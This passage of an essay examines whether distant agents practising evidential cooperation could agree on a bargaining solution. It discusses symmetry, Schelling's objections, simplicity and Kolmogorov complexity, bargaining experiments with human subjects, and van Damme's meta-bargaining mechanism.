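Whether this game is symmetric depends on the units, though Stastny and colleagues call it asymmetric. If we double the second agent's numbers, the options become (4, 2) and (2, 4), which are mirror images. In the 1950 paper, Nash counts a problem as symmetric if some choice of utility functions makes it so. An agent who accepts scale invariance will therefore see two equally placed agents and choose the even lottery. But the symmetry argument doesn't apply if an agent thinks the original numbers are comparable, because that agent will see an unequal problem. The two would have to settle whether utilities are comparable before they could agree that their positions are symmetric.

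Changing the units makes the options mirror images only because 4 × 1 equals 2 × 2. If option 1 gave (5, 1), no choice of units would do this. The Nash rule would then choose option 1 with probability 2/3, for an expected (4, 1.3), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would choose it with probability 6/11, for about (3.6, 1.5). The utilitarian and egalitarian rules would still select (5, 1) and (2, 2). The four rules would therefore give four different answers, even though each treats the agents alike in every symmetric problem.

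No change of units makes A and B's problem in the running example symmetric either, so choosing between (6, 3) and (7.2, 2.4) requires another axiom in addition to the symmetry argument.

### Is unequal division irrational?

Economists have also disputed the argument in the symmetric case, where it looks strongest. Schelling (1980) attacks it in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory*, a 1959 article reprinted as an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling quotes Harsanyi's defence of the symmetry axiom, that a rational bargainer won't expect a rational opponent to grant "larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions".

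Schelling asks us to imagine two people who can divide $100 as soon as they agree how. A dollar is worth the same to both, and both know this. They readily agree on $80 for the first and $20 for the second. Neither seems to have made a mistake. The second person expected the first to demand $80, the first expected the second to accept $20, and each knew what the other expected. If the second had insisted on $50, at least one of them would have been wrong about the other. We may wonder how they came to expect an 80–20 split, but we can't call them irrational unless we make symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

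A defender of symmetry could reply that this would never happen, because if the smallest unit is a cent, there are 9,999 ways to give each person something, and two people are very unlikely to settle on the same unequal one by chance. Schelling's answer is that they need a clue, and that any clue will do if each is confident that the other will use it. They might have seen "A $80, B $20" on a blackboard, or read that two other people in their position divided the money that way. Equality is also a clue, and often a good one, but how often people choose it over other clues depends on what they notice, which we can't learn from a mathematical argument.

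Schelling makes a similar point about games like Bach or Stravinsky. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had argued that any case for one of the good outcomes applies equally to the other, so both players seem bound to lose. Schelling replies that the players can avoid this only with a clue that distinguishes between them, and that a rational player should accept the smaller share if the clue favors the other player. The example of the private coins above shows what the players would lose by refusing.

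Schelling's examples concern people who can talk, but he argues that talk would make little difference if the negotiation were perfectly symmetric. Suppose a bell ends the talks at midnight, and the players get what they have claimed if their latest offers are compatible. There is a last moment when either can change an offer, and neither can see or answer the other's move in time. The negotiation therefore ends in a game without communication, which either player can force by refusing to agree earlier. If both know how that game would end, neither will agree beforehand to accept less than it would give them. A and B are like these players just before midnight, except that they have had no earlier conversation to supply a clue.

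Harsanyi continued to look for rational principles that would remove the indeterminacy. In *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (1962), he reports that a few extra postulates are enough to give a definite solution to every known class of games. Some of them require the players' expectations about each other to be consistent. If that means only that the expectations must fit together, the people who split the money 80–20 meet the requirement, and Harsanyi still needs symmetry to exclude them. According to *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, Alessandro Innocenti's history of the dispute, later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's approach. This is weak evidence that he was right, because symmetry gives theorists definite solutions to study, whereas a theory of blackboards and bulletins would need experiments.

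Harsanyi's position is stronger for A and B than for two people in a room, because distant agents have no shared surroundings to help them coordinate. Schelling accepts that in a game with no details except its mathematics, symmetry might be the only thing the players could use. But he adds that even mathematics has too many kinds of symmetry and uniqueness to single out one solution. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had proposed a solution that conflicts with Nash's, and Schelling suggests that mathematicians may not share enough of a "mathematical aesthetic" to coordinate on one answer.

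In 1953 Nash also dropped his earlier justification of the axiom, which appealed to equal bargaining skill, arguing that intelligent players with full information have no use for such skill. He now took the axiom to mean that only differences between players that appear in the mathematical description of the game matter. This account suits A and B better, since it doesn't require them to bargain. But it assumes that players will ignore everything outside the description, which Schelling denies, and that they agree on what the description should include.

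### Symmetric in what respect?

The usual description of a bargaining problem includes the utilities that the agents can reach together but leaves out who makes them possible. Suppose the feasible gains are all the pairs with x + y ≤ 3 and neither x nor y below 0. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1.5, 1.5). Now suppose that A can raise B's utility by 4 while losing 1, but B can raise A's utility only by giving up an equal amount of its own. A's help creates the whole surplus of 3, and B gives back 2.5 so that both gain 1.5. The set of feasible gains would be the same if A and B switched roles.

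Someone who thinks that larger contributors deserve more will deny that A and B are in symmetric positions. Someone else could answer that A would not help without B's payment, so both are equally necessary. The symmetry axiom leads to the result that the second view supports, but it does not justify that view, because it applies to a description that omits the contributions.

Treutlein makes this objection to anonymity, a version of the axiom for any number of agents. He thinks the relative size of the agents' contributions should affect what is fair. He prefers to account for this through coalitional stability, which requires that no group of agents could all do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating among themselves. An agent who took a lot and contributed little would risk being left out. With only two agents this doesn't help, because an agent who leaves has no one else to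 cooperate with, and neither would accept a compromise worse than no deal anyway.

The number of agents on each side raises another difficulty. Treutlein describes three agents, two of whom have the same utility function. Without a deal, their utilities are (2, 2, 1). Cooperating creates a surplus of 1, which they divide between the shared goal and the third agent's goal. If the shared goal gets s, the two agents who hold it each gain s, and the third gains 1 − s.

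Each agent could gain at most 1, so under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution all three gain the same amount, and the outcome is (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution maximises s × s × (1 − s), which is largest when s is 2/3, so the outcome is about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein's paper gives 2.3 for the third agent, but this must be an error, because that agent starts at 1 and gets a third of the surplus.

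Treutlein thinks it is wrong for a goal shared by two of the three agents to get only half of the surplus. If the three agents had different goals, each would get a third, so two agents with the same goal should get two thirds between them. But this division is also open to objection. If n agents share a goal and one agent opposes them, the Nash solution gives the shared goal n/(n + 1) of the surplus, which is 90% when n is 9. An agent who could copy itself before the trade would therefore get more for its goal without contributing anything more.

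Both solutions respect symmetry between agents. In this example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also divides the surplus equally between the two goals, while the Nash solution favours the goal with more supporters. The symmetry axiom doesn't settle whether the parties to the trade are the goals or the agents who hold them, so it doesn't settle whether the third agent faces one party or two.

This choice affects the running example. If two agents held A's goal and one held B's, the Nash solution would maximise x²y and select (8, 2) instead of (6, 3), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would stay at (7.2, 2.4). Two agents who accept Nash's axioms could therefore act on different divisions because they counted the parties differently. Counting would be hard for participants in evidential cooperation, who cannot observe each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog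 post about how such cooperation might work in practice, suggests weighting value systems by how common and how powerful their supporters are. This weighting gives up equality between goals and, because it includes power, equality between agents.

### Would similar reasoners find the same axioms?

Similarity might lead to agreement in another way, even if the problem isn't symmetric. If A looks for plausible axioms and finds some, B, who reasons much as A does, will look for them too and find the same ones. Treutlein hopes, for this reason, that similar agents would adopt the same solution. He offers this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, so we have to ask what the agents would need to have in common.

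Agents that reason in the same way can still choose different divisions. Suppose A and B each consider the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, and each is slightly biased towards axioms that suit it. A would get 6, 7.2 and 4 from these solutions, while B would get 3, 2.4 and 4. A therefore favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain, and B favours the egalitarian solution, which gives them equal gains, so they act on different divisions. Their reasoning is still correlated, since A's choice of a convenient axiom is good evidence that B has also chosen a convenient one, but it isn't evidence that they have chosen the same axiom.

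The blog post uses the term "superrationalizing" for a closely related mistake, in which the rule an agent thinks it follows differs from the one that guides its behaviour. Its example involves the followers of two value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most other cooperators share, so they are content to think crudely about what benefits the majority, and they expect everyone else to think crudely too. Complicatedists have unusual priorities, so they take special care to protect minorities, and they expect everyone else to be just as careful. Each group treats its own conclusion as evidence of what others will conclude, although it reached that conclusion for a reason that others don't share.

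The post's remedy is for each agent to ask which rule would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it, and then apply that rule to its own circumstances. Agents following the same rule may then act quite differently. This would discourage A and B from favouring themselves, but it wouldn't tell them which rule to follow. If both used the Nash solution, or both used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would leave no mutual gains unclaimed. To say which solution produces larger gains overall, they would need a common scale for measuring A's gains and B's.

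A and B could also try to ignore which of them they are. The post's example is two brothers sharing a pizza. Before either knew who would be hungrier, both might have agreed that the hungrier one should get more, and they could stick to that after finding out. Agents who reasoned like this would be in symmetric positions again, at least when they chose the rule. But according to the post, distant agents probably don't have any such starting point, since even someone who has thought little about the arrangement will have a rough idea of whether it favours their values. An agent who commits to it because it expects to win can't assume that those who expect to lose will commit as well, since, in the post's words, "small asymmetries can break the entanglement of decision algorithms".

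The agents also have to differ in some way, or they would have nothing to trade. Two people who want opposite things can still accept the same proof, but axioms about dividing gains are assumed rather than proved, and an agent's sense of which ones are plausible may come from the same history that gave it its goals. For example, a species whose ancestors survived by sharing food equally might find equal gains obvious, and might for the same reason have goals that other species don't share. If so, the agents most likely to agree with A about the axioms are those who want what A wants.

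Treutlein's model gives an idea of how much agents would lose this way. Suppose there are very many agents with equal resources, each with one of two goals, and that the benefit to each goal grows with the square root of what an agent spends on it. If each agent thinks that half of the others have the other goal, an even trade can raise its expected utility by about 41%. If it thinks that only a quarter do, the best even trade raises it by about 5%. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly. So an agent has little to gain from the trade if it is confident about the terms only because nearly all its fellow cooperators also share its goal.

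Human theorists provide some evidence that similar agents can still choose different principles of division. Nash, Kalai, Smorodinsky and Braithwaite knew much of the same mathematics and all looked for reasonable principles, but they didn't all settle on the same ones. They are surely more alike than most pairs of agents from different civilisations would be. But none of them would have lost anything by proposing a different solution from the others. A and B would, so each has a reason to give up an axiom it finds attractive for one it expects the other to choose.

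## Would the simplest solution be the one that everyone finds?

If A and B care more about matching than about whose axioms are better, each should choose the division that the other is most likely to guess. People who have to guess each other's choices often settle on something simple, like the numbers 1 to 5 in the telegram example. Treutlein argues that simplicity also favours the Nash solution, and that agents in many parts of the universe would therefore think of it first.

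### Why strangers might find the Nash solution

Treutlein argues that A's choice of a solution can be evidence that B has chosen the same one only if the solution is parsimonious. If A used a rule with many arbitrary details, it would have no reason to think that B had chosen the same details. He thinks a solution is more likely to be parsimonious if it follows from plausible axioms.

Economists have written a great deal about bargaining, so he expects that they have already found the most plausible solutions and the easiest ones, and that strangers are more likely to find these too. A can therefore choose from the existing literature instead of inventing its own rule.

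Treutlein discusses two solutions from that literature in detail, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and thinks the Nash solution has simpler axioms when there are many agents. Besides Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment, it needs only one axiom, either independence of irrelevant alternatives or Lensberg's stability. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he cites a list from 2018 with three more axioms. The first is individual monotonicity. The second is a weakened form of independence, which applies only if removing outcomes shrinks every agent's best possible gain in the same proportion. The third guarantees each of n agents at least 1/n of its best possible gain. Treutlein finds this list much more contrived, and so less likely to occur to strangers.

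His remaining evidence is the number of papers about each solution. He searched Google Scholar for the names of the two solutions, alone or with words such as "noncooperative", and consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash's. He admits that this may be a founder effect, since Nash is more famous and published first. He still expects many civilisations to discover the Nash solution first, because it simply maximises the product of the gains.

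The comparison of axioms matters only if strangers look for axioms. If they look for rules, "give everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain" is as easy to state for a thousand agents as for two, but it needs an extra clause. Suppose three agents can each gain up to 1, but the gains of the first two cannot add up to more than 1. Equal fractions would give all three a half, even though the third could have 1 without reducing the others' gains. Imai's extension fixes this by continuing to raise the gains of those who can still benefit, but it makes the rule longer.

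The number of papers is weaker evidence. Most of the economists who wrote them had read about the Nash solution, so the papers are not thousands of separate discoveries. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, also give a practical reason for economists to prefer scale-invariant solutions. In a model of wage bargaining, such a solution gives the same agreement whether the problem is written in terms of wages, working hours or utility. This is convenient for modelling, but it gives A no reason to expect B to choose one. They also quote Thomson's remark that the Nash solution naturally comes up often in theoretical research because it satisfies many invariance conditions, whereas "the man on the street" readily accepts the monotonicity axioms that lead to its rivals.

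The order of discovery does not clearly favour the Nash solution either. Utilitarians proposed adding up people's welfare long before 1950, and people were sharing things equally long before that. Treutlein's prediction is more plausible if it applies only to agents who have already decided that utilities have no common scale.

Such agents would have another reason to like the Nash solution. As Treutlein points out, it is continuous, so a small change in the problem changes the outcome only slightly. A and B would have to estimate each other's options separately, and their estimates would probably differ a little, but with the Nash solution they would still aim for nearly the same point. Treutlein believes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also continuous. The utilitarian solution is not, so a small change can move the outcome from one end of the sloping edge to the other.

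### What each rule needs

The Nash solution is not the only one with a short formula. Let x and y be the agents' gains over the disagreement point, and let a and b be their best possible gains. Apart from ties, each of these solutions maximises a single quantity:

| Solution | Maximises | Disagreement point | Best possible gains | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | xy | needed | not needed | not needed |
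| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of x/a and y/b | needed | needed | not needed |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of x and y | needed | not needed | needed |
| Utilitarian | x + y | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Relative utilitarian | x/a + y/b | needed | needed | not needed |

The formulas are about equally long, but they need different inputs. Only the Nash solution needs neither a common scale nor the best possible gains. This is a real advantage over the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, since A and B might use different exchange rates. The advantage over the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is smaller, because anyone who knows the feasible set can work out a and b from it.

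One advantage of the utilitarian solution is that it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. If A could get 2 without a deal, the Nash solution to the running example would move from (6, 3) to (7, 2.5), but the point with the largest total would stay the same. Agents who were unsure what would happen without a deal might find it easier to agree to maximize a sum than a product.

Simplicity can't be the only criterion, since some very simple rules are useless. "Do nothing for each other" and "maximise x" are both shorter than any rule in the table. To exclude them, an agent has to require mutual gains and equal treatment. It then has to decide what equal treatment means, which supporters of different axioms already disagree about.

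It is also unclear whether A and B should look for a simple rule or a simple point. They face only one problem, and some of its points are easy to describe without bargaining theory. The point (4, 4) is the corner where the sloping edge meets the cap on B's utility, and (8, 2) is the midpoint of that edge. Both descriptions hold whatever units we use. An agent looking for the most conspicuous point might choose either of these, while an agent looking for the simplest scale-invariant rule might choose (6, 3). If the boundary were a smooth curve, it would have no corner, and agents would have less reason to choose a conspicuous point over a general rule.

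### Measuring simplicity

Mathematicians can measure a rule's simplicity precisely by its description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that carries it out. If every capable agent ranked the solutions by description length, and their rankings agreed, they could all choose the shortest.

The length depends on the programming language. Let K_L(r) be the description length of rule r in language L, and K_M(r) its description length in language M. If both languages can express every computation, then there is a constant c such that

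|K_L(r) − K_M(r)| ≤ c

for every rule r. The reason is that we can always run a program written in M on a computer that understands only L, by first giving the computer an interpreter for M written in L. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. The same argument works in the other direction, so c need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters.

An interpreter of a few thousand bits makes almost no difference for a program a billion bits long, but bargaining rules are short, and the interpreter may be much longer than any of them. Suppose the Nash solution takes 40 bits in L and 60 in M, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes 60 in L and 40 in M. The theorem allows this as long as c is at least 20, so it doesn't determine which solution is simpler.

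Whether the utilitarian or the Nash solution is simpler can depend on how agents record their gains. The utilitarian solution, which adds gains, may seem simpler than the Nash solution, which multiplies them, since we can define multiplication as repeated addition. But some agents might record gains as logarithms, perhaps because they find proportional changes more natural. Since log x + log y = log(xy), the same short program that finds the utilitarian solution, by adding the recorded gains and choosing the largest total, would give these agents the Nash solution.

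These differences could greatly affect what the agents expect. A common way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit it takes to describe. A difference of 20 bits then makes one solution about a million times as likely as the other. If A thought in L and B thought in M, A would be nearly certain that both would choose (6, 3), and B would be nearly certain that both would choose (7.2, 2.4).

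If the agents did share a language, though, a very small difference in simplicity could be enough for them to coordinate. Suppose each thinks that the other will choose either (6, 3) or (7.2, 2.4), and that a mismatch leaves both with nothing. A should choose (6, 3) if it is more than 1.2 times as likely as (7.2, 2.4). B should choose (7.2, 2.4) if it is more than 1.25 times as likely as (6, 3). A difference of a third of a bit makes the simpler solution about 1.26 times as likely, which exceeds both thresholds, so both agents could choose either solution if they both knew that it was slightly simpler.

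A defender of the argument from simplicity could say that capable agents will have similar languages because they live in similar worlds. They all need to count, measure and compare, so they will all have short expressions for the operations they use most. This is plausible for counting and addition, but it is much less clear that they would all find a product easier to express than a minimum, and the argument depends on agreement about such details. The agents would also have to find the shortest program for each rule. No general procedure can do this, so even two agents with the same language might rank the rules differently because one had found a shorter program than the other.

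### Reaching the same rule from different directions

Direct evidence of which rules are easy to find would be better than a theoretical measure of simplicity. If people who start from different problems keep arriving at the same rule, it is probably not just an accident of one person's approach. In 1963 Harsanyi found a general rule that has several well-known solutions as special cases. In 2022 Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, reached the same rule by a different route before learning of Harsanyi's paper.

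The rule connects the Nash solution with two others. The Shapley value divides money among people who produce it together. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join the project, averaged over every order in which people could join one at a time. Suppose Ann can make $2 alone, Ben can make nothing alone, and together they can make $10. If Ann joins first, she adds $2 and Ben adds $8. If Ben joins first, he adds nothing and Ann adds $10. On average, Ann gets $6 and Ben gets $4.

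The coco value applies to two players who can pay each other. It comes from the cooperative-competitive decomposition that Rachmilevitch later adapted. The players choose the outcome with the largest total and split that total equally. They then work out who would finish ahead, and by how much, if each tried only to maximize their lead over the other. The player who would finish behind pays the other half of that lead.

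A and B have no money, but we can instead use the rate at which they could exchange utility. At (10, 1), a small move along the edge means A loses two units for each unit B gains, so we count each unit of B's utility as worth 2. The total gain is then x + 2y = 12, and an equal split gives each agent 6 of these common units, which is 6 for A and 3 for B in the original units. Starting from (10, 1), the calculation therefore gives (6, 3), and starting from (6, 3), it gives (6, 3) again. Harsanyi's rule selects outcomes that this calculation leaves unchanged, and in any ordinary bargaining problem the only one is the Nash solution.

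Harsanyi wanted to extend the Nash solution to games with no given disagreement point, where each player chooses what to do if the talks fail, knowing that this choice will affect the terms of a deal. Diffractor was trying to extend the coco value to games without money. The Nash solution appeared as a special case, which Diffractor had not expected.

This is better evidence than the number of papers, because Diffractor wasn't trying to derive the Nash solution. But the two derivations have a lot in common. Both researchers knew the Nash solution and the same branch of mathematics. The coco value already splits the surplus equally when neither player would win the contest, and using the local exchange rate makes the result scale invariant. With both properties in place, it is less surprising that the Nash solution appears.

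Diffractor then rejected the general rule because it rewards threats. Suppose Ann and Ben can make $10 together and nothing alone, so each gets $5. Ann then buys a device that would cost her $1 to use and would cost Ben $7. Using it would put her $6 ahead of Ben, so under the coco value he pays her half of that, $3. She gets $8 and he gets $2, although she never uses the device. A player can therefore profit by inventing worse and worse ways to hurt others.

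One of Diffractor's proposed replacements requires the players to fall back on actions that neither would want to change if the talks failed. Ann would not pay $1 to hurt Ben once she had nothing to gain from it, so her device would no longer help her and they would split the $10 equally. But many games have several such fallbacks, and someone has to choose among them. A later proposal averages over cases in which different players have the initiative. It resists more threats, but Diffractor is unsure whether it resists enough. For ordinary bargaining problems, it gives a new solution that depends less on the disagreement point than Nash's does and sometimes allows more than one outcome.

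A defender of Harsanyi's rule could answer that a dislike of threats is part of human morality, and that a theory of ideal bargaining should not assume it. The objection also doesn't apply directly to A and B, whose disagreement point is fixed. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter in evidential cooperation, because nobody makes explicit threats, though he allows that it might, for the same reasons that bargaining theory does. But A and B may want one rule for every game. If A accepts Harsanyi's rule and B rejects it because of its results in games with threats, they may choose different divisions even when no threat is possible.

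### What people choose

Researchers have tested bargaining solutions by paying people to divide money. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, recruited thirty pairs of male undergraduates for an early test of Nash's axioms. The members of each pair sat across a table and could talk freely. If they failed to agree, they got only a dollar for taking part.

Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one person in each pair could get at most 60 cents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give that person 37.5 cents, but every pair again chose 50 cents each, as the Nash solution predicts. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution gives each person 30 chips, worth 60 cents to the first and 30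 cents to the second. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so that both got 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen concluded that people had violated scale invariance, probably because they compare each other's gains whenever they can.

Someone might object that money is not utility, since a person who cares less about each additional cent might accept an unequal number of chips for reasons unrelated to comparing gains. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a 1979 experiment they designed to avoid this problem. Pairs of players bargained over 100 lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was that player's chance of winning a personal prize. Each player could get only the prize or nothing, so we can set the utility of the prize to 1 and of nothing to 0. A player with 40% of the tickets then has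 a utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

In the most informative game, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. The Nash solution gives each player half the tickets. To equalise expected winnings, the player with the smaller prize would need 75 tickets and the other 25, a difference of 50. In the eleven pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets on average. In the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the average difference was less than 3.

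The pairs who knew less may have been following the Nash solution or just splitting the tickets equally. Roth and Malouf tested this in a further experiment with chips. In some games the available chips satisfied x + 2y ≤ 150, so one player had to give up two chips for the other to gain one. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution gives the players 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference of 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips usually took 50 each, and the average difference was between 2 and 8 chips. When players knew that a chip was worth three times as much to one of them, most agreements fell somewhere between equal chips and equal money.

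So these players tended to equalise whatever they could both see, but usually not if it meant wasting anything. In another game, one player could have up to 60% of the tickets for a larger prize and the other up to 30%, and neither's share reduced the other's. Of nineteen pairs, seventeen chose 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each.

More recent evidence also favours equality. Navarro and Veszteg had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo work in pairs to divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that the participants sold for real money. Each pair had five minutes to exchange messages and offers. The twelve versions differed in how many eggs the hens laid for each person, the taxes on large earnings, and how many hens each person would get without a deal. About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements allocated all the hens. The most common agreements gave both people equal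 earnings. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted the results poorly.

Some participants gave up money to be equal. In one version, the first person's hens laid one egg each and the second person's laid two. Each would get 60 hens without a deal, so the second could earn 120 without agreeing to anything. The Nash solution gives each person 75 hens, so they earn 75 and 150. Equal earnings require giving the first person 100 hens and the second 50, so both earn 100, which is 20 less than the second would earn without a deal. Only 47% of the agreements in this version left both people at least as well off as no deal. Equal earnings became rare when they would have cost someone 62% or more of what they could get by refusing. On average, the agreements were closest to a rule that splits earnings equally unless this would leave someone worse off than no deal. In that case, the rule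 gives that person exactly the no-deal amount and the other person the rest.

This is evidence against the idea that everyone would think of the Nash solution first. But the participants in all these experiments could talk and compared amounts in dollars, chips, euros or yen, whereas A and B can't talk and have no common currency. Before they could equalise something that both could see, they would have to decide what to equalise.

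### Choosing without talking

In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues had groups of twelve students play a version of the demand game without talking, with random anonymous partners and lottery tickets as payoffs. The shape of the feasible set kept four solutions well apart: the egalitarian at (4.1, 4.1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky at (6.8, 3.4), the Nash at (8.4, 2.9) and the utilitarian at (9.9, 2.1).

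Each group first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents, whose demands gradually approached one of the four solutions. The students then played forty rounds against each other. The practice led groups to start near the solution they were trained on, although the utilitarian solution was the hardest to teach. Groups trained on the egalitarian solution soon left it. Their median demands were on average 0.7 tickets away from it at the start of real play and 2.6 away at the end. Groups trained on the utilitarian solution also moved away, while those trained on the Nash solution finished only 0.13 tickets from it.

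This could mean that people find the Nash solution once they have enough experience, but the experiment couldn't clearly separate that solution from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The players were slightly unsure which demands were compatible, and Nash's theory of noisy demands predicts an outcome near his solution in such a game. But they could only make demands in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which left twelve exact equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), a range that includes points near both solutions. Binmore and colleagues found that convergence to one of these equilibria explained the results very well.

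The students also had information that A and B lack. Between rounds, a display showed them the latest demands of everyone they might meet, so they could adjust their own. A and B will never learn whether their choices matched, so the students' demands at the start of real play are more relevant to their case. By then, a few minutes of practice had been enough to lead different students to expect very different divisions.

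Experience also affected what the students thought was fair. After the last round, they marked a fair amount for each player. Each group's median answer closely followed the median demand it had ended up with. People who find a division obviously fair may therefore be reporting what they are used to.

### From people to other minds

Navarro and Veszteg found little difference between Paris and Tokyo, which suggests that the preference for equal earnings isn't specific to one culture. But people in both cities are human, use money and learn the same arithmetic. Nydegger and Owen explain the equal splits partly by norms of fairness in their own society. We can't tell from agreement between people whether they are responding to a reason that any capable agent would recognise or to something in their common history.

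Human choices are more relevant if B reasons much as humans do, which evidential cooperation requires to some extent. An argument from similarity meant to support the Nash solution could then support equal division instead, because people usually choose it. Treutlein could reply that students trying to earn a few dollars are the wrong comparison, because anyone considering cooperation with distant strangers has probably thought about bargaining for a long time and would resemble an economist more than a typical student. That is reasonable, but economists usually choose the Nash solution for a model or a theorem, where they don't need to match a stranger's choice. In a better test, people who know the main solutions would divide something without talking and without a common currency.

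The difficulty would remain if we ran that test on language models. The human text they are trained on discusses equal division, and probably covers the Nash solution far more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If two models chose the same division, it might be only because they had learned from the same books and papers. Their agreement would be good evidence that they could coordinate with each other, and perhaps with people, but weak evidence about an agent that had never encountered human writing.

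## Could agents who favour different solutions agree on how to choose between them?

People who disagree about a law can still accept the result of a vote on it. Similarly, A and B could disagree about fair division and still reach one outcome if they accept the same rule for combining their views. They would then need only a canonical way to settle disagreements about solutions, which might be easier to find than a canonical solution.

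### Principles that suit the people who choose them

Whoever chooses the axioms usually has a stake in the result. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a negotiation between his own company and one 2,000 times larger. The larger company could buy ingredients at much lower prices, so a deal would save $5 million. Its negotiators asked for $4 million of that, arguing that money mattered much less to them, so they needed $4 million to gain as much utility as the smaller company would get from $1 million. Nalebuff's side answered that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up $4 million and take $1 million. That split would leave both companies about equally far, in utility, from the outcome each wanted most. Each side argued from the same fact to the split that favoured it. Nalebuff adds that people can choose between Nash's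 axioms and Kalai and Smorodinsky's in the same self-serving way.

Even two agents who accept all of Nash's axioms can disagree like this. Nalebuff's example, dividing a serving of broccoli, is our running example in different units. If we measure gains from (0, 0), the axioms give (6, 3). We could instead measure each agent's sacrifice, which is how far it falls short of its best possible payoff (12 for A and 4 for B). At the point (12 − 2y, y), A sacrifices 2y and B sacrifices 4 − y, or 8 − 2y if we double B's units. The set of possible sacrifices becomes symmetric if we add some outcomes that are very bad for B. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require the smallest equal sacrifices, and independence of irrelevant alternatives lets us remove the added outcomes without changing the solution. The sacrifices are equal when 2y = 8 − 2y, so the division is (8, 2).

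A would therefore prefer to count sacrifices, and B would prefer to count gains. B can point out that the agents would end up at (0, 0) without a deal, while no deal could give both of them their best payoffs. Nalebuff acknowledges this difference but thinks people can judge fairness equally well by gains or by sacrifices.

Nalebuff then looks for solutions that give the same answer for gains and sacrifices. Any efficient solution that does this and also satisfies a narrower version of independence must lie between the relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which here means between (4, 4) and (7.2, 2.4). This excludes (8, 2). But Nalebuff needs another axiom to get a single answer. A modified symmetry axiom leads to (4, 4), which B would like, and an axiom of reciprocity leads to (7.2, 2.4), which A would like.

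A and B can't persuade each other with convenient principles, but they may still be biased towards such principles, as in the earlier example of similar reasoners.

### Van Damme's mechanism

A meta-bargaining mechanism is a rule that takes a bargaining problem and the solution each agent favours, and selects one outcome. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) introduces the best-known one. Each agent names a solution and claims what that solution would give it. If the claims cannot both be met, the mechanism removes every outcome that gives either agent more than it claimed. It then applies both solutions to the remaining outcomes, which may change the claims, and repeats these steps until the claims converge.

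Suppose A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names the Nash solution. A claims 7.2 and B claims 3. These claims cannot both be met, because 7.2 + 2 × 3 is 13.2, which is over the limit of 12. The mechanism therefore removes all outcomes that give A more than 7.2 or B more than 3.

In the smaller set, A's best possible payoff is 7.2 instead of 12, and B's is 3 instead of 4. Solving x/7.2 = y/3 together with x + 2y = 12 gives about (6.55, 2.73), so A's claim falls to 6.55. The Nash solution is still (6, 3), so B still claims 3. In the next round A's claim falls to about 6.26, and then to 6.13. If A's last claim was c, its next claim is 12c/(c + 6). A's claim always stays above 6, but each round removes more than half of the excess over 6, so the outcome approaches (6, 3).

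B's claim stays the same because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The point (6, 3) is available in every round, so removing other outcomes makes no difference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each agent's best possible payoff, and A's falls in every round to whatever A last claimed.

If B names the Nash solution, A can't get more than 6. As long as A claims at least 6, B keeps claiming 3, which leaves at most 6 for A. If A ever claims less than 6, it can't get more than it claimed. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 3 if A names the Nash solution. Neither can gain by naming something else, so both naming the Nash solution is an equilibrium.

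If both agents name the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B gets 2.4 but could get 3 by switching to Nash, so this is not an equilibrium. Van Damme showed that, within a large class of solutions, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice for both agents in every bargaining problem. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) points out that the conditions on this class concern risk aversion and do not include independence. An agent who rejects independence, Nash's most disputed axiom, can therefore still have a reason to name his solution.

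Some restriction on the class is necessary, because otherwise the process can get stuck. If A names the Nash solution and B names the egalitarian solution, A claims 6 and B claims 4, which are incompatible. The removal leaves both (6, 3) and (4, 4) in place, and since both solutions satisfy independence, neither claim changes in any later round. The same thing happens if A names the weighted Nash solution that gives (8, 2) and B names the ordinary Nash solution.

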